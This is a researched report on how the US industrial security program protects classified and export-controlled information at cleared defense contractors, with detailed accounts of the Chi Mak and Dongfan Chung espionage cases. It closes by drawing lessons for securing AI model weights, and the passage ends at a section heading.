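# Espionage and technology theft at cleared US defense contractors, and what it implies for protecting AI model weights

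## What does the US industrial security program protect?

A cleared defense contractor is a private company that the US government has found eligible to receive classified information, usually so that it can design, build or maintain equipment for the armed forces. Foreign governments have been taking technology from these companies for decades. Employees and former employees have passed on designs and expertise for warships, spacecraft and stealth aircraft, and intruders abroad have copied aircraft files over the network. This history has drawn new attention because US officials now want to protect AI companies' technology too. Cleared contractors are the obvious precedent because they are private firms that hold technology foreign states want and work under government security rules. How good a precedent they are depends partly on how much of a contractor's property those rules cover.

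The rules belong to the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush founded in 1993 by Executive Order 12829. The National Archives (2026) still hosts meetings of the program's advisory committee. The rules are set out in 32 CFR Part 117, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The Defense Department turned what had been its own manual into a federal regulation in December 2020 and amended it in August 2021, and the government's online edition shows it in force on 17 July 2026. Five agencies share authority over the program, including the Department of Energy for nuclear information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), called the Defense Security Service until 2019, clears and inspects companies for the Pentagon and the many agencies that have signed up to use its services.

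### How a company becomes cleared

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and can do so only if the company needs access to classified information to compete for or carry out work. Because the process starts from a government need, a company with secrets worth stealing but no classified work cannot join the program, even if it wants the help.

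DCSA then looks at the company itself. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful dealing. It must also disclose its foreign ties on a standard form, and too much foreign ownership, control or influence will disqualify it. The company appoints a facility security officer to run its security and another official to run a program against insiders who misuse the access or knowledge their jobs gave them. One person may hold both posts. A senior manager remains accountable for the whole security program and cannot delegate that accountability. All of these officials need clearances of their own.

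If the company passes, it receives a facility clearance, a finding that it is eligible on security grounds for classified information up to a stated level. The three levels are based on the harm to national security that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

A facility clearance alone does not allow a company to store classified material on its premises. *How to become a cleared facility* (Allen, 2022), a briefing for universities, distinguishes "possessing" from "non-possessing" organizations. Staff of a non-possessing company can work with classified material only at a government site or another contractor's site. To store the material itself, a company needs further approval and must have approved safes, vaults or specially constructed rooms. It also needs separate authorization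 for the computers it plans to use to process classified information. A government official assesses these systems, and the company appoints a manager to oversee their security.

A personnel clearance is the government's finding that a particular person may have access to classified information up to a stated level. A clearance alone does not entitle its holder to see any particular information. Under the NISPOM, a contractor may show an employee a classified item only if the employee has the right clearance, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need to know. Need to know means that someone who already holds the information has decided that the employee requires it to do a task on a classified contract. For example, an engineer with a Secret clearance who works on an aircraft's landing gear is not entitled to see its Secret radar figures. Contractors must also keep requests for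 clearances to the minimum that the work requires, and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees" for later use.

Once a company is in the program, DCSA inspects it at intervals that depend on risk. Inspectors usually give notice but may arrive without it, and they can examine employees and every area and container under the company's control. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, after which the senior manager certifies in writing that it has done so and has taken corrective action. A company that cannot or will not protect classified information can lose its clearance. DCSA can also take the lesser step of invalidating the clearance, which bars the company from new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the customer agrees. Inspections are meant to verify that the contractor "is protecting classified information" and following the NISPOM, but most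 of what a large manufacturer owns is not classified.

### Four kinds of information on one aircraft

Suppose a cleared company is building a patrol aircraft for the Navy. Its files include the distance at which an enemy radar can detect the aircraft, a drawing of a hinge in the landing gear, and the company's estimate of what each wing costs to make.

The detection distance is classified, which means the government has formally marked it at one of the three levels because its disclosure would harm national security. Only an official with written authority can make the original decision to classify information. For each classified contract, the Navy gives the company guidance that identifies the specific elements needing protection, and the guidance for this contract lists detection distance as Secret. An engineer who copies the figure into a new report must carry the marking over, a step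 called derivative classification. All the NISPOM's rules apply to the figure, including the requirements that it be stored in a safe, processed on an authorized computer, and shown only to cleared people with a need to know.

The hinge is not on the Navy's list, so the drawing is unclassified. It is still technical data, which covers information needed to design, make, operate or repair a defense article. Defense articles are the items on the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The company generally needs a license before it sends the drawing abroad or gives it to a foreign person, even one who works in the same office. The Commerce Department applies a similar rule to technology that is less military in nature. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that, under the department's Export Administration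 Regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. Companies manage this with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what.

Export rules depend on who receives the information and where. Unlike classification, they don't require a vault or background checks on American staff. A US citizen who takes the hinge drawing home to a garage in California may be breaking company policy, but has not yet exported anything.

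The same drawing is probably also controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. If the company drew the hinge for the Navy under the contract, the drawing very likely qualifies. The CUI rules, in 32 CFR Part 2002, bind agencies directly and apply to companies mainly through contracts, which also set cybersecurity requirements for the unclassified networks that hold such files. Under the NISPOM, compliance with CUI requirements is "outside the scope of the NISP and this rule." DCSA may assess a contractor's handling of CUI during an ordinary inspection, but only if a classified contract includes CUI provisions and the company has received specific guidance on how the assessment will work.

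The wing estimate is proprietary data. No official has decided that it needs protection, and no inspector will ask where the company keeps it. If the estimate is valuable because it is secret, and the company takes reasonable measures of its own choosing to keep it secret, it is a trade secret, and the law offers remedies against someone who steals it.

These kinds overlap more than the example suggests, and only classified information and CUI exclude each other by definition. The secret detection distance is also technical data, because the regulation's definition of technical data includes classified information about defense articles, so a spy who sends it abroad violates two bodies of law. If the company had designed the hinge years earlier with its own money, the drawing would still be technical data and could also be a trade secret. The company's own copy would not be CUI, though, because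 it neither came from an agency nor was made for one. If the company includes its wing estimate in a bid, the Navy's copy may become CUI while the company's original remains only proprietary.

### A status of the company, not of its property

A clearance makes a company and its people eligible to receive classified information from the government. It does not extend to anything else they own, so the wing estimate would remain an unclassified business record even if someone locked it in the vault with the Secret reports.

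The company also could not fix this by stamping the estimate "Secret". The Code of Federal Regulations sets two conditions for classifying information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract. The information must incorporate classified information to which the contractor already had access, and it must be at least partly owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. A contractor that thinks its invention should be classified must protect it as if it were classified, send it to an interested agency and wait for a decision. Nuclear technology is the notable exception. The Atomic Energy Act, which was written for that field alone, lets the Department of Energy classify certain nuclear information that private parties generated themselves.

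The NISPOM's policy section gives the program two aims, to protect classified information and to "preserve our Nation's economic and technological interests." In practice, the second aim limits the burden that the program may place on industry, though the phrase alone could be read as a promise to guard valuable technology of every kind. The detailed provisions don't support that broader reading. Where the same section returns to economic and technological interests, it states that redundant or unnecessary security requirements impede them.

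Unclassified files at a cleared company get some protection as a by-product of the program. Many of the people who handle them have been through a background investigation. The company must report actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations to the FBI, with no exception for unclassified targets. It must also report suspicious approaches to its cleared employees. The insider-threat program is narrower, because harm to company information can count as an insider threat only to the extent that it affects the duty to protect classified information. A spy who wanted only the hinge drawing would have to get past the company's ordinary office security, its export procedures, and colleagues who might notice and report the spy.

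The Defense Department has proposed extending one part of the clearance process to unclassified work. Under a draft acquisition rule described by the National Law Review, certain bidders would have to file the foreign-ownership form through DCSA's system before they could win a contract. The department says it wants to close a perceived gap through which adversaries could reach sensitive unclassified information and intellectual property. The proposal addresses who owns a company, but not theft of drawings by a trusted employee.

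### Model weights, and why AI policy looks to contractors

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the code to run them, they reproduce the model's abilities. Someone who copies both needs only computers large enough to run them, and doesn't have to learn a manufacturing process as someone with a stolen drawing of a hinge would. A developer that trains a model with its own money for its own customers holds the weights as proprietary data, much as the aircraft company holds its wing estimate.

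That mismatch between value and legal status explains much of the interest in stronger arrangements. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) argued that laboratories working toward potentially superintelligent systems still operate like commercial technology companies, and that the country should treat them as strategic national assets. RAND, a policy research organization, has sketched several ways to make AI developers meet security standards. One is a government program that would authorize developers for federal use, probably the closest of them to a facility clearance. Government help became official policy in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The help may include personnel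 vetting, threat intelligence, better data center security, and technical support like what the government gives defense suppliers. The published text does not grant the companies facility clearances or classify their weights, but it also calls for a classified annex.

The US government has already applied export controls to AI models without having to classify them. On 12 June 2026, according to Just Security, the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a license to release two of its models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off access to both models worldwide until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

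The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let a Commerce Department center test their models in classified environments. Details of these tests can be classified without changing the classification status of the weights on the developers' own servers.

AI companies may find it easier to adopt contractors' practices than their legal status. Just Security proposes that AI companies vet employees according to their access, and that they adapt the government's guidelines for personnel clearances to vet the few people who could move raw weights. Adopting need to know would be a bigger change. On a classified contract, someone has to decide that each person who sees information needs it for the job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that,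 according to five people familiar with the company's practices, anyone at OpenAI who could access its code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI responds that it invests heavily in security against insiders and foreign states.

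## How did Chi Mak pass naval technology to China?

Chi Mak, an engineer at a Navy contractor in California, copied technical papers from his job onto disks and gave them to his brother to carry to China. FBI agents stopped the brother at Los Angeles International Airport on 28 October 2005, and a jury convicted Mak in 2007. Like the hinge drawing described earlier, the papers were unclassified technical data that was illegal to export without a license. Investigators believe Mak had already passed China far more over two decades, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

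### An engineer who worked on quiet ships

Mak came to the United States from China in 1978 and became a citizen in 1985. By 2005 he was a senior electrical engineer at Power Paragon, an L-3 Communications subsidiary in Anaheim that designed and built power systems for Navy ships and submarines. OC Weekly's *The Boring Identity*, which drew on the court files, reports that he held a Secret clearance and had access to more than 200 Navy projects. Neither the indictment nor the appeal ruling gives dates for the clearance, so it is unclear how much of his career it covered.

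Mak may have obtained his security clearance dishonestly. At sentencing, Judge Cormac Carney said that Mak had lied on his immigration and security clearance forms, according to the Associated Press' *Engineer gets 24.5 years in prison* (2008). The report doesn't identify the false answers. Prosecutors believed that Mak had hidden ties to Communist China when he immigrated.

In an affidavit described in the Los Angeles Times' *Four Accused of Stealing U.S. Secrets* (2005), the FBI identified Mak as lead project engineer on Power Paragon's research for the Quiet Electric Drive, a Navy project to reduce noise from submarines and warships. Enemies look for submerged submarines mainly by listening, so a quieter one can get closer before anyone hears it. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the ruling on Mak's appeal, Judge Milan Smith called noise "a submarine's greatest vulnerability." Details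 of the drive could help China quiet its own vessels and might also help it find American ones.

### What the FBI found before the flight

The case began with a tip that technology was leaking from Power Paragon. Jim Gaylord, the FBI's lead agent, told the podcast Secrets and Spies that the tip did not name Mak and that agents identified him by working out who had access to the leaked technologies. In his 2005 affidavit, however, Gaylord described the initial information as concerning Mak, his wife and his brother.

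Agents began watching Mak in early 2004, with permission from the secret court that authorizes intelligence surveillance. They tapped his phones, hid microphones in his car and office cubicle, and hid cameras in his house. While Mak and his wife were on vacation, agents entered the house and saw technical documents in piles a foot or two high. Gaylord thought arresting Mak then would have led to little punishment. Keeping the papers at home broke the rules, but the FBI wanted evidence that Mak was following instructions from China and delivering what he collected.

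On 7 February 2005, agents recovered the scraps of two tasking lists (a foreign official's written requests to a source) from Mak's trash, according to The Washington Times (2007). One was machine-printed and contained requests for information on submarine torpedoes, the electronics of aircraft carriers and a space-based system for intercepting signals. The other was handwritten in Chinese and named nine technologies. The Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008) adds that the lists included instructions for Mak to attend seminars and put what he learned there onto disks.

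Mak's lawyers answered that scientists often receive such requests from China. That is a reasonable explanation for the lists alone, but agents also found documents in Mak's home that related to the items on them. Both brothers also had code sheets, in which "supermarket" stood for good material, "hospital" for something wrong and "cinema" for retire. Mak testified that a niece had invented the code for messages about a sick relative. He called it ridiculous but admitted copying it out and giving it to his brother, as The New York Sun's *Engineer Convicted of Spying for China* reported.

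Much of the detail about the surveillance comes from Gaylord's recollections, which call for some caution. He has published a book about the case. In a review titled *The FBI's Pursuit of Chi Mak and the Challenge of Modern Spycraft*, Jean-Thomas Nicole found the book rich in detail but at times prejudiced in its language. Gaylord also remembers searching the trash for nearly two years before the lists turned up, which is hard to fit between early 2004 and February 2005.

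### From the office to the airport

According to Gaylord, Mak sometimes got files out of Power Paragon by asking the company's IT officer to put them on a disk because they were too large to email. He implied that he wanted to share them with other engineers. The officer knew that Mak had a clearance and did as he asked, and Mak then took the disk home.

The *Second Superseding Indictment*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, describes the final handover day by day. On 18 October 2005 Mak's sister-in-law, Fuk Li, bought two plane tickets. The next day his brother, Tai Mak, phoned a contact in China and said that he worked for "Red Flower of North America" and would arrive with an "assistant." On 23 October Mak and his wife, Rebecca Chiu, also an electrical engineer, copied papers onto three disks and gave them to Tai. Two days later Tai's son, Billy, encrypted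 the contents and copied them onto a single disk. The family wrapped that disk in women's clothing and packed it in a suitcase.

The main steps alleged in the indictment are well supported. Mak's four relatives later pleaded guilty to related offenses, and the FBI had the disk and video of the Sunday copying session. Gaylord said that the microphones picked up the couple discussing a recipient in China, Pu Pei-Liang, and saying that Mak would explain the material to him after retiring there. The linguists were about two weeks behind on the recordings, so Gaylord told them to skip ahead to that Sunday.

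The appeal ruling describes one disk in the luggage with three encrypted files, which fits the account in the indictment. The files held a paper on the Quiet Electric Drive, a paper on solid-state power switches for ships and a presentation on the future of power electronics. Authorities said the family had hidden them beneath music files. Some early press reports instead mention three encrypted disks.

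This arrangement spared Chi Mak the riskiest part of the journey. Only he had agreed to follow a cleared company's rules. Tai Mak was an engineer for a Hong Kong television channel, not Power Paragon, so the company's security staff had no reason to watch him. Tai's wife traveled with him, and his son handled the encryption.

The FBI had hoped to keep the investigation secret for longer. Gaylord wanted to arrest Tai Mak and Li at the airport over suspected immigration fraud and seize the disk, without letting Mak learn that the FBI knew about his own activities. But officials who feared for the Navy's technology insisted on arresting everyone at once. On the night of 28 October, agents detained Tai Mak and Li before they could board a flight to Hong Kong on their way to Guangzhou, and arrested Mak and Chiu at their home in Downey. They arrested Billy Mak seven months later.

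A search of the Downey house turned up more than 1,000 pages marked NOFORN, a label that bars foreigners from seeing a document. Fred Witham, Power Paragon's head of security, testified that the company strictly forbade employees to take documents home. The Los Angeles Times' *Accused spy’s defense bolstered by e-mails* reported that three Power Paragon engineers had said at an earlier hearing that taking NOFORN papers home was common practice. Witham said he had not known. If the engineers were right, Mak's colleagues would not have found it unusual to see him leave with a stack of restricted papers.

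### The dispute over what was secret

At the trial, which opened in March 2007, Mak's lawyers did not deny that he had meant the papers for people in China, but argued that he was free to send them. None of the papers on the disk was classified, and both reports behind the export charges had been the subject of talks at engineering conferences that foreigners attended. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Once-hyped Chinese ‘spy’ case goes to the jury*, a co-author had also presented one of them in Scotland. Defense witnesses testified that the American Society of Naval Engineers had sold some of the material on its website until the government stopped the sales, months after the arrests. Two officials from Power Paragon's parent company said that the paper on power switches was not sensitive and that its release to China posed no threat.

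Prosecutors replied that unclassified did not mean public. In their opening statement, reported in The New York Sun's *Prosecution*, they said that the Navy left such papers unclassified because classifying them all would cost too much. They also argued that Mak had no right to present the reports. Witham testified that Mak lacked the company's approval, and that the company would have needed permission from the State Department. The defense produced emails from 2004 in which Mak told his supervisor and the company's president that he planned to attend a conference, but the emails don't show that anyone had cleared the paper for release.

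A defense lawyer told the jury that no document carried an export warning, but The Washington Times (2007) reported that the documents in the luggage were marked "proprietary" and "restricted" for export. The evidence of what Mak knew was stronger. He had received extensive training in export rules, and four days before the attempted export he had emailed a colleague a question about submarines for the Quiet Electric Drive project. The email made it hard to claim that he didn't know the drive had a military use.

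Prosecutors said that the encryption program was custom-made and that investigators could not have broken it without a key found at Tai Mak's home. The defense said it was an unsophisticated program meant to hide the papers from Chinese customs officials, and that Chi Mak may not have known about it because the encryption took place at his brother's house. But according to Gaylord's account of the recordings, the couple talked about Tai's job of encrypting the files.

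Some critics of the prosecution had a stake in the case. Before the verdict, the Los Angeles Times quoted Clif Burns, an export lawyer, as an expert who had been following the trial. He called the government's position on public information "outlandish." Burns later disclosed in the Export Law Blog's *Here We Go Again* (2008) that he had advised the defense on this issue. He also wrote that the jury could convict only if it found that the papers were not public, and suggested that jurors may have decided that the naval engineers' conference was not open to the general public.

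Agents from the FBI and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service testified that Mak confessed, in an interview after his arrest, to sending defense technology to China for two decades. They did not tape this interview, although they taped others, and the defense said their notes left out some of the supposed admissions. Mak denied confessing. According to the Associated Press (2007), he told the court that the agents asked whether Pu worked for Chinese intelligence, the army or the government, and that he answered no, no and "I don't know." He said Pu was an acquaintance who looked after his sister-in-law's elderly mother. Investigators described Pu as Mak's handler and a researcher at a military-funded center at Zhongshan University in Guangzhou.

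Both accounts of the interview are hard to trust. The agents did not tape it, and Mak admitted that he had lied to them on the night of his arrest about his relatives in China and how often he had traveled there. Judge Carney later said that Mak had also committed perjury on the witness stand.

### Verdict and sentences

Prosecutors never charged Mak with espionage. They first accused him of stealing government property. On 15 November 2005, a grand jury replaced that accusation with a single charge of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Acting as Foreign Agents* (2005). Prosecutors added the export charges later. The trial jury found him guilty of conspiracy, two attempts to export technical data, acting as an unregistered agent of China and lying to federal agents.

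Smith's appeal ruling dates the verdict to 7 May 2007, but 10 May is more likely. The lawyers finished their arguments on Monday 7 May, the jury deliberated for two and a half days, and newspapers reported that the verdict came on the 10th.

On 24 March 2008 Judge Carney sentenced Mak to 293 months in prison, a little over 24 years, and fined him $50,000. Prosecutors had asked for 30 years and the defense for 10. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2012, and Mak died in prison, according to Gaylord.

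His relatives got much shorter terms through plea agreements. Chiu admitted to acting as an unregistered agent, and the Associated Press reported a three-year sentence. Tai Mak admitted to conspiring to break the export laws under an agreement that capped his sentence at 10 years. Li and Billy Mak admitted to aiding the export offense. Billy was sentenced to time served. The Justice Department reported the same sentence for Li, while the Associated Press reported three years of probation. All four faced deportation.

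### What reached China before 2005

The two papers at the center of the trial did not reach China on that trip, because the FBI had the disk. The trial therefore proved an attempt, a conspiracy and a relationship with the Chinese government, but not that any particular document had ever reached China.

Prosecutors came closest to proving a delivery to China with a proposal for the power system of the DD(X), a planned Navy destroyer. They alleged in the indictment that Mak gave the document to his brother Tai by 11 February 2004 and exported it to China around March. The judge dismissed that charge before the jury began deliberating. The Washington Times reported that prosecutors had dropped it because they regarded Tai as the courier and planned to pursue him for it instead. Tai eventually pleaded guilty to conspiracy, so the delivery of the DD(X) document remains an allegation.

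The larger claims rest mostly on Mak's disputed confession and on unnamed officials. In November 2005, such officials told The Washington Times (2005) that the family had been sending military secrets to China since 1990, and that the case could prove among the most damaging since that of John Walker, who sold Navy codes to Moscow. Officials later told the same newspaper that Mak had given his brother key details of the radar central to the Navy's Aegis air-defense system in 2001, and had compromised the electrical system of the Virginia-class submarine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judges Refuse to Free Brothers in Chinese Spy Case*, authorities said Mak had told them he began spying in 1983 and had admitted passing on information about an electromagnetic launcher for aircraft carriers. None of these claims led to a separate conviction, and prosecutors called no witness who said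 that Mak had given information to the Chinese.

The 2005 trip was still probably not the first. Mak had traveled to China or Hong Kong about every other year since 1980, and he had a Hong Kong residency card that let him enter the mainland without a stamp in his US passport. The family's codes and division of labor suggest they had done this before. Agents also found a letter in his home in which a Chinese official recommended him as a safe channel for Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Boeing. This evidence supports the claim that Mak had been helping China for years, but it doesn't show which technologies he passed on.

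The losses are just as hard to measure. The defense argued that the papers were outdated and described technology too far from working to be of much use to China. Gaylord believes losses of this kind would cost American lives in a war. Judge Carney, who heard all the trial evidence and sentenced Mak near the top of the range, wrote that "we will never know the full extent of the damage."

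## How did Dongfan Chung take aerospace documents for decades?

Dongfan "Greg" Chung was a Boeing engineer who spent most of his career on the Space Shuttle. A Chinese official had advised him to use Chi Mak as a safe channel. When agents searched Chung's home in September 2006, they found about 300,000 pages from Boeing and from Rockwell, whose space division Boeing had bought. In 2009, Judge Cormac Carney convicted him of economic espionage and of acting as an unregistered agent of China. There is strong evidence that Chung sent bomber manuals to China in the 1980s, but nobody has established whether China received the hundreds of shuttle specifications he printed in 2002 and 2003.

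### An engineer with a Secret clearance

Chung was 10 when his family fled from China to Taiwan during the civil war, according to Binder and Northrop's *The PLA's Unlikely Wingman* (2020). He moved to the United States in the 1960s and became a citizen in 1972. He worked on the Chinook helicopter and the B-52 bomber at Boeing, and on the F-15 fighter at McDonnell Douglas. In 1973 he joined Rockwell as a stress analyst, an engineer who calculates whether a structure can bear the loads on it. For most of the next three decades he analyzed the space shuttle's forward fuselage.

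According to Judge Carney's trial decision, *United States v. Chung* (2009), Chung held a Secret clearance from 1973 until 2002, which obliged him to disclose foreign travel and contacts with foreign officials. He noted such contacts in his journals, writing that he had dined with Chinese consuls and hosted an aviation official at home. Carney did not say whether Chung reported these contacts or whether anyone at the company asked about them.

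In 2002 Boeing moved parts of the shuttle program to Houston, and Chung declined to go. He retired that September, according to Judge Susan Graber's appeal ruling, *United States v. Chung* (2011), although Carney wrote that Boeing laid him off. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, Boeing hired him back as a contractor to help evaluate the crash, and he stayed until the day of the search. Neither judge mentions a clearance for this second period. Chung could still use a restricted database of shuttle specifications, which required engineers to have a password and a need to know.

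### Requests from China

In his earliest known letter to China, from 1979, Chung told a professor at the Harbin Institute of Technology that he had sent graduate course materials, a book and some magazine articles. He also wanted to contribute to the Four Modernizations, China's program to improve its military and other industries. The Associated Press' *Engineer tried in spying case* (2009) quotes a letter to a contact at the institute in which he wrote that he was proud of what the Chinese people had achieved and regretted having contributed nothing.

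The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Convicted of Economic Espionage* (2009) dates the first "tasking" letters from China to 1979, but requests for company secrets probably began later. Graber found no evidence that Chung had agreed to send the professor anything the public couldn't get. The professor, who had since become a US citizen, told Chung's lawyers after the trial that Chinese intellectuals worldwide talked about the modernizations without meaning to support the regime.

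By 1985 Chung was dealing with Chen Qinan, a project manager at a Chinese state aviation trading company. Chen wanted to know how American engineers designed aircraft and armed helicopters and how they calculated fatigue life, the time a part can take repeated loads before it fails. They arranged for Chung to visit China for a "technical exchange," and Chung offered to talk about the shuttle too. His letters show that he knew the government restricted some of what he was offering. He wrote that information about the shuttle was "classified as secret," and he apologized that he had only part of the helicopter information because the Defense Department controlled it.

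He went that summer, and on 14 July, at an aircraft factory in Nanchang, he received a tasking list of more than 45 technical questions, some of them about US military aircraft. After he got home, he mailed the factory's chief engineer answers to the questions he had been unable to answer there. He also collected 27 manuals for China, 24 of them from Rockwell's B-1 bomber division, and arranged for a Chinese consul in San Francisco to deliver them. According to Carney, the B-1 manuals carried a notice against sharing them outside Rockwell and selected federal agencies. This is the best documented delivery in the case, and Graber accepted that it took place.

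Gu Weihao, an official in China's aviation ministry, brought Mak into the correspondence. Gu visited Chung in Los Angeles and wrote to him in March 1986 to ask for advice on damage tolerance, a structure's ability to hold up after it cracks. On 2 May 1987 he asked for help with the shuttle and with the design of a 150-seat airliner. He proposed meeting in Guangzhou in a "small setting" and offered to pay for the trip. Gu suggested that Chung could say he was visiting relatives, or that an art academy could invite Chung's wife, an artist, and Chung could accompany her. Gu had asked Mak to visit Chung with a small present, and he told Chung to send information through Mak because this channel was "much safer than others."

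Gu repeated the advice in April 1988, adding that Chung need not limit himself to the subjects they had discussed in the United States. Chung took so long to reply that Gu wrote again in December. When Chung wrote back, he apologized for the delay but did not mention the requests. Gu reported in 1992 that he had retired. The two remained friends, and Chung noted in his journal that he wrote to Gu as late as February 2003, but nobody knows what the later letters said.

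These letters show that Gu wanted Chung to use Mak, but not that Chung did. Carney found that Chung had sent information to China through Mak, as well as by mail, by sea freight and through the consulate. But neither judge identifies a particular document that Chung passed to Mak.

### Lectures, printouts and an index

In April 2001 Chung gave talks on the shuttle at Peking University and Shanghai University. He had spent weeks preparing and recorded in his journal how he read shuttle materials and organized his slides. Agents later found several briefings in his house that contained proprietary details, and Carney concluded that Chung had passed this information to his audiences. That is an inference, because the journal doesn't identify the slides he used. Carney also mentioned another presentation from the house, written for a Chinese delegation that visited Rockwell in 1990. It had none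 of the sensitive details, so an engineer could evidently describe the shuttle to Chinese visitors without revealing them.

The next year Chung began to take material from the Shuttle Drawing System, a Boeing database of specifications for work on every part of the shuttle. He had signed an agreement in 2001 acknowledging that export controls covered its contents. Agents later recovered about 600 time-stamped printouts from the database. Chung had printed 514 of them between learning that he would lose his job and leaving for China on 25 September 2002. He used correction fluid on more than a third of the documents he downloaded before the trip, covering details such as the user name or the time of printing. On one he covered a warning that the contents were proprietary. On another he wrote Mak's name in Chinese and his home and work phone numbers.

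Chung went to China that September for the National Day celebrations and recorded only sightseeing in his journal. In January 2003, while out of work, he started an index of the specifications on his home computer. He noted 21 sessions of sorting and typing over the following weeks, and in late March he wrote that he had finished. By the fall he was working at Boeing again and downloading more specifications. He last changed the index on 15 December 2003 and flew to China 12 days later. Graber wrote that no direct evidence showed what Chung did on that trip or whether he delivered any documents.

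### How the FBI found him

Chung came under suspicion only because the FBI was investigating Mak. When agents searched Mak's house in October 2005, they found Chung's contact details in several address books. They interviewed Chung in April 2006. He told them that he had met Mak in 1992 through a Mr. Gu, whom he described as an exchange scholar. But his journals, which the agents had not yet seen, record visits with Mak in 1990.

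In June 2006 agents searched Mak's house again and found the 1987 letter. They also found a tasking list with an "urgent need" for fighter plane manufacturing standards and requests for a NASA structural analysis program and Boeing's chemical milling methods. Mak was a naval engineer without access to this information, so the agents suspected that the list was for Chung. The list did not name Chung, and it was in an envelope addressed to Mak, with his sister's return address. Graber accepted that this weakened it as evidence. But Chung had access to the information, and agents later found documents in his house that matched the requests.

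Agents then searched Chung's trash five times in August and September 2006. Each time they found technical documents tucked between the pages of Chinese newspapers, more than 1,000 pages in total. Chung later explained that he had not wanted NASA documents blowing around the dump. He had probably been doing this for a long time, because he wrote in his journal that he "got rid of old newspaper" on 27 occasions from November 2004 onward. The first of those entries came 11 months before the FBI arrested Mak, so fear of the investigation can't explain all of them.

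On 11 September 2006 Chung agreed to let agents search his house. Besides the shuttle papers, they found documents on the Delta IV rocket, the F-15, the B-52 and the Chinook. Graber put the total at more than 300,000 pages, about 250,000 of them in binders in an unfinished storage area under the house. The Department of Justice reported more than 250,000 pages for the house and crawl space together. That matches Graber's number for the storage area alone, so the courts' total is probably more complete.

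### What Boeing did to protect the papers

Armed guards checked identification at the entrance to Boeing's plant, and the company reserved the right to search employees' belongings and cars. It trained its engineers not to share documents with outsiders and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Managers had to approve access to the documents later cited in the charges. Both courts held that Boeing had done enough for those documents to count as trade secrets. Boeing had failed to keep its papers in the building, but the legal standard does not require that.

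If Chung had taken all 300,000 pages home at an even rate between 1973 and 2006, he would have carried about 35 pages each working day, few enough to fit easily in a briefcase. But he may well have moved many of them in bulk. He told agents that he took documents home when his division was closing its old site, because the company would otherwise have destroyed them. Neither judge mentions guards ever searching his bag or car.

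Boeing's rule against taking papers home had an informal exception. Chung's supervisor, William Novak, testified that engineers sometimes took work home to finish an assignment and were expected to bring it back within days. Other engineers said the same. Neither ruling mentions anyone checking whether the papers came back. Mak's colleagues had described a similar habit at Power Paragon, and at both companies this habit made it look ordinary for an employee to leave with documents.

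The company's protection of individual documents was uneven. It had marked only two of the four antenna documents in the case as proprietary, and it locked up none of them. It had much stricter rules for two Delta IV documents. Employees had to lock up paper copies at night and could not take them out of the facility, but Chung had both documents at home. According to Scientific American's *Former Boeing engineer convicted of handing over trade secrets on the shuttle*, prosecutors stated in the indictment that he had never worked on the Delta IV. If so, he should not have had access to either document. Neither judge explains how he got them.

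The restricted database required a password and an access agreement, but these did not stop Chung once he had a legitimate account. Neither ruling mentions Boeing questioning him when he printed more than 500 specifications shortly before leaving. A few months later, the company gave him access again.

### What prosecutors proved

Prosecutors had five years from the date of a crime to bring charges. They indicted Chung on 6 February 2008, so they had to prove crimes committed after 6 February 2003, and nearly all the letters were older than that. They charged him under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 with possessing trade secrets in order to benefit China. A person commits that offense for as long as he keeps the papers, and Chung still had them in 2006. The charge also did not require proof of a transfer to China. The Associated Press reported that Chung's lawyer, Thomas Bienert, predicted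 in his opening statement that there would be no evidence of one. Chung's was the first economic espionage case to reach trial.

Prosecutors based these charges on six documents from the 300,000 pages. Two described the Delta IV's tail service mast, which feeds fuel to the rocket and swings clear in less than a second at launch. Boeing had spent five years and nearly $50 million developing the mast. Carney called the documents a "do-it-yourself kit" for another engineer, and on appeal Chung did not dispute that these two documents were trade secrets.

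The other four documents concerned a phased array antenna, a flat antenna made up of many small elements, which NASA considered for the shuttle but never installed on it. Two listed the tasks and hours that the installation would take. Like the wing estimate, they were valuable because a rival could use them to work out Boeing's costs and underbid it. The other two were slide presentations. Boeing engineers had already presented similar material at a NASA conference that competitors attended, but Graber held that the slides still contained a secret because the engineers had not revealed the number of elements in the antenna.

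When Chung was indicted, the Department of Justice also alleged that he took trade secrets about the C-17 military transport aircraft. None of the six documents behind his convictions concerned the C-17, so that claim remains an allegation.

The appeals court upheld all the convictions but took a narrower view of the conspiracy. Carney had found that Chung conspired with nine people, including the Harbin professor and several consuls. Graber accepted only Mak as a co-conspirator within the five-year period. She relied on the arrangement from the 1980s, Mak's name on the printout, and the downloads and indexing that followed. This evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming, since Chung and Mak were friends and a phone number on a printout could have been just a reminder. Graber only had to decide whether a rational judge could have convicted on the evidence.

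In explaining Chung's prison sentence, Graber also wrote that he had given Chinese officials nonpublic information about the Delta IV and the X-37 space vehicle. Her summary of the evidence includes no example of this. It shows that he had documents on both at home and had sent other material to China years earlier.

### The book he said he was writing

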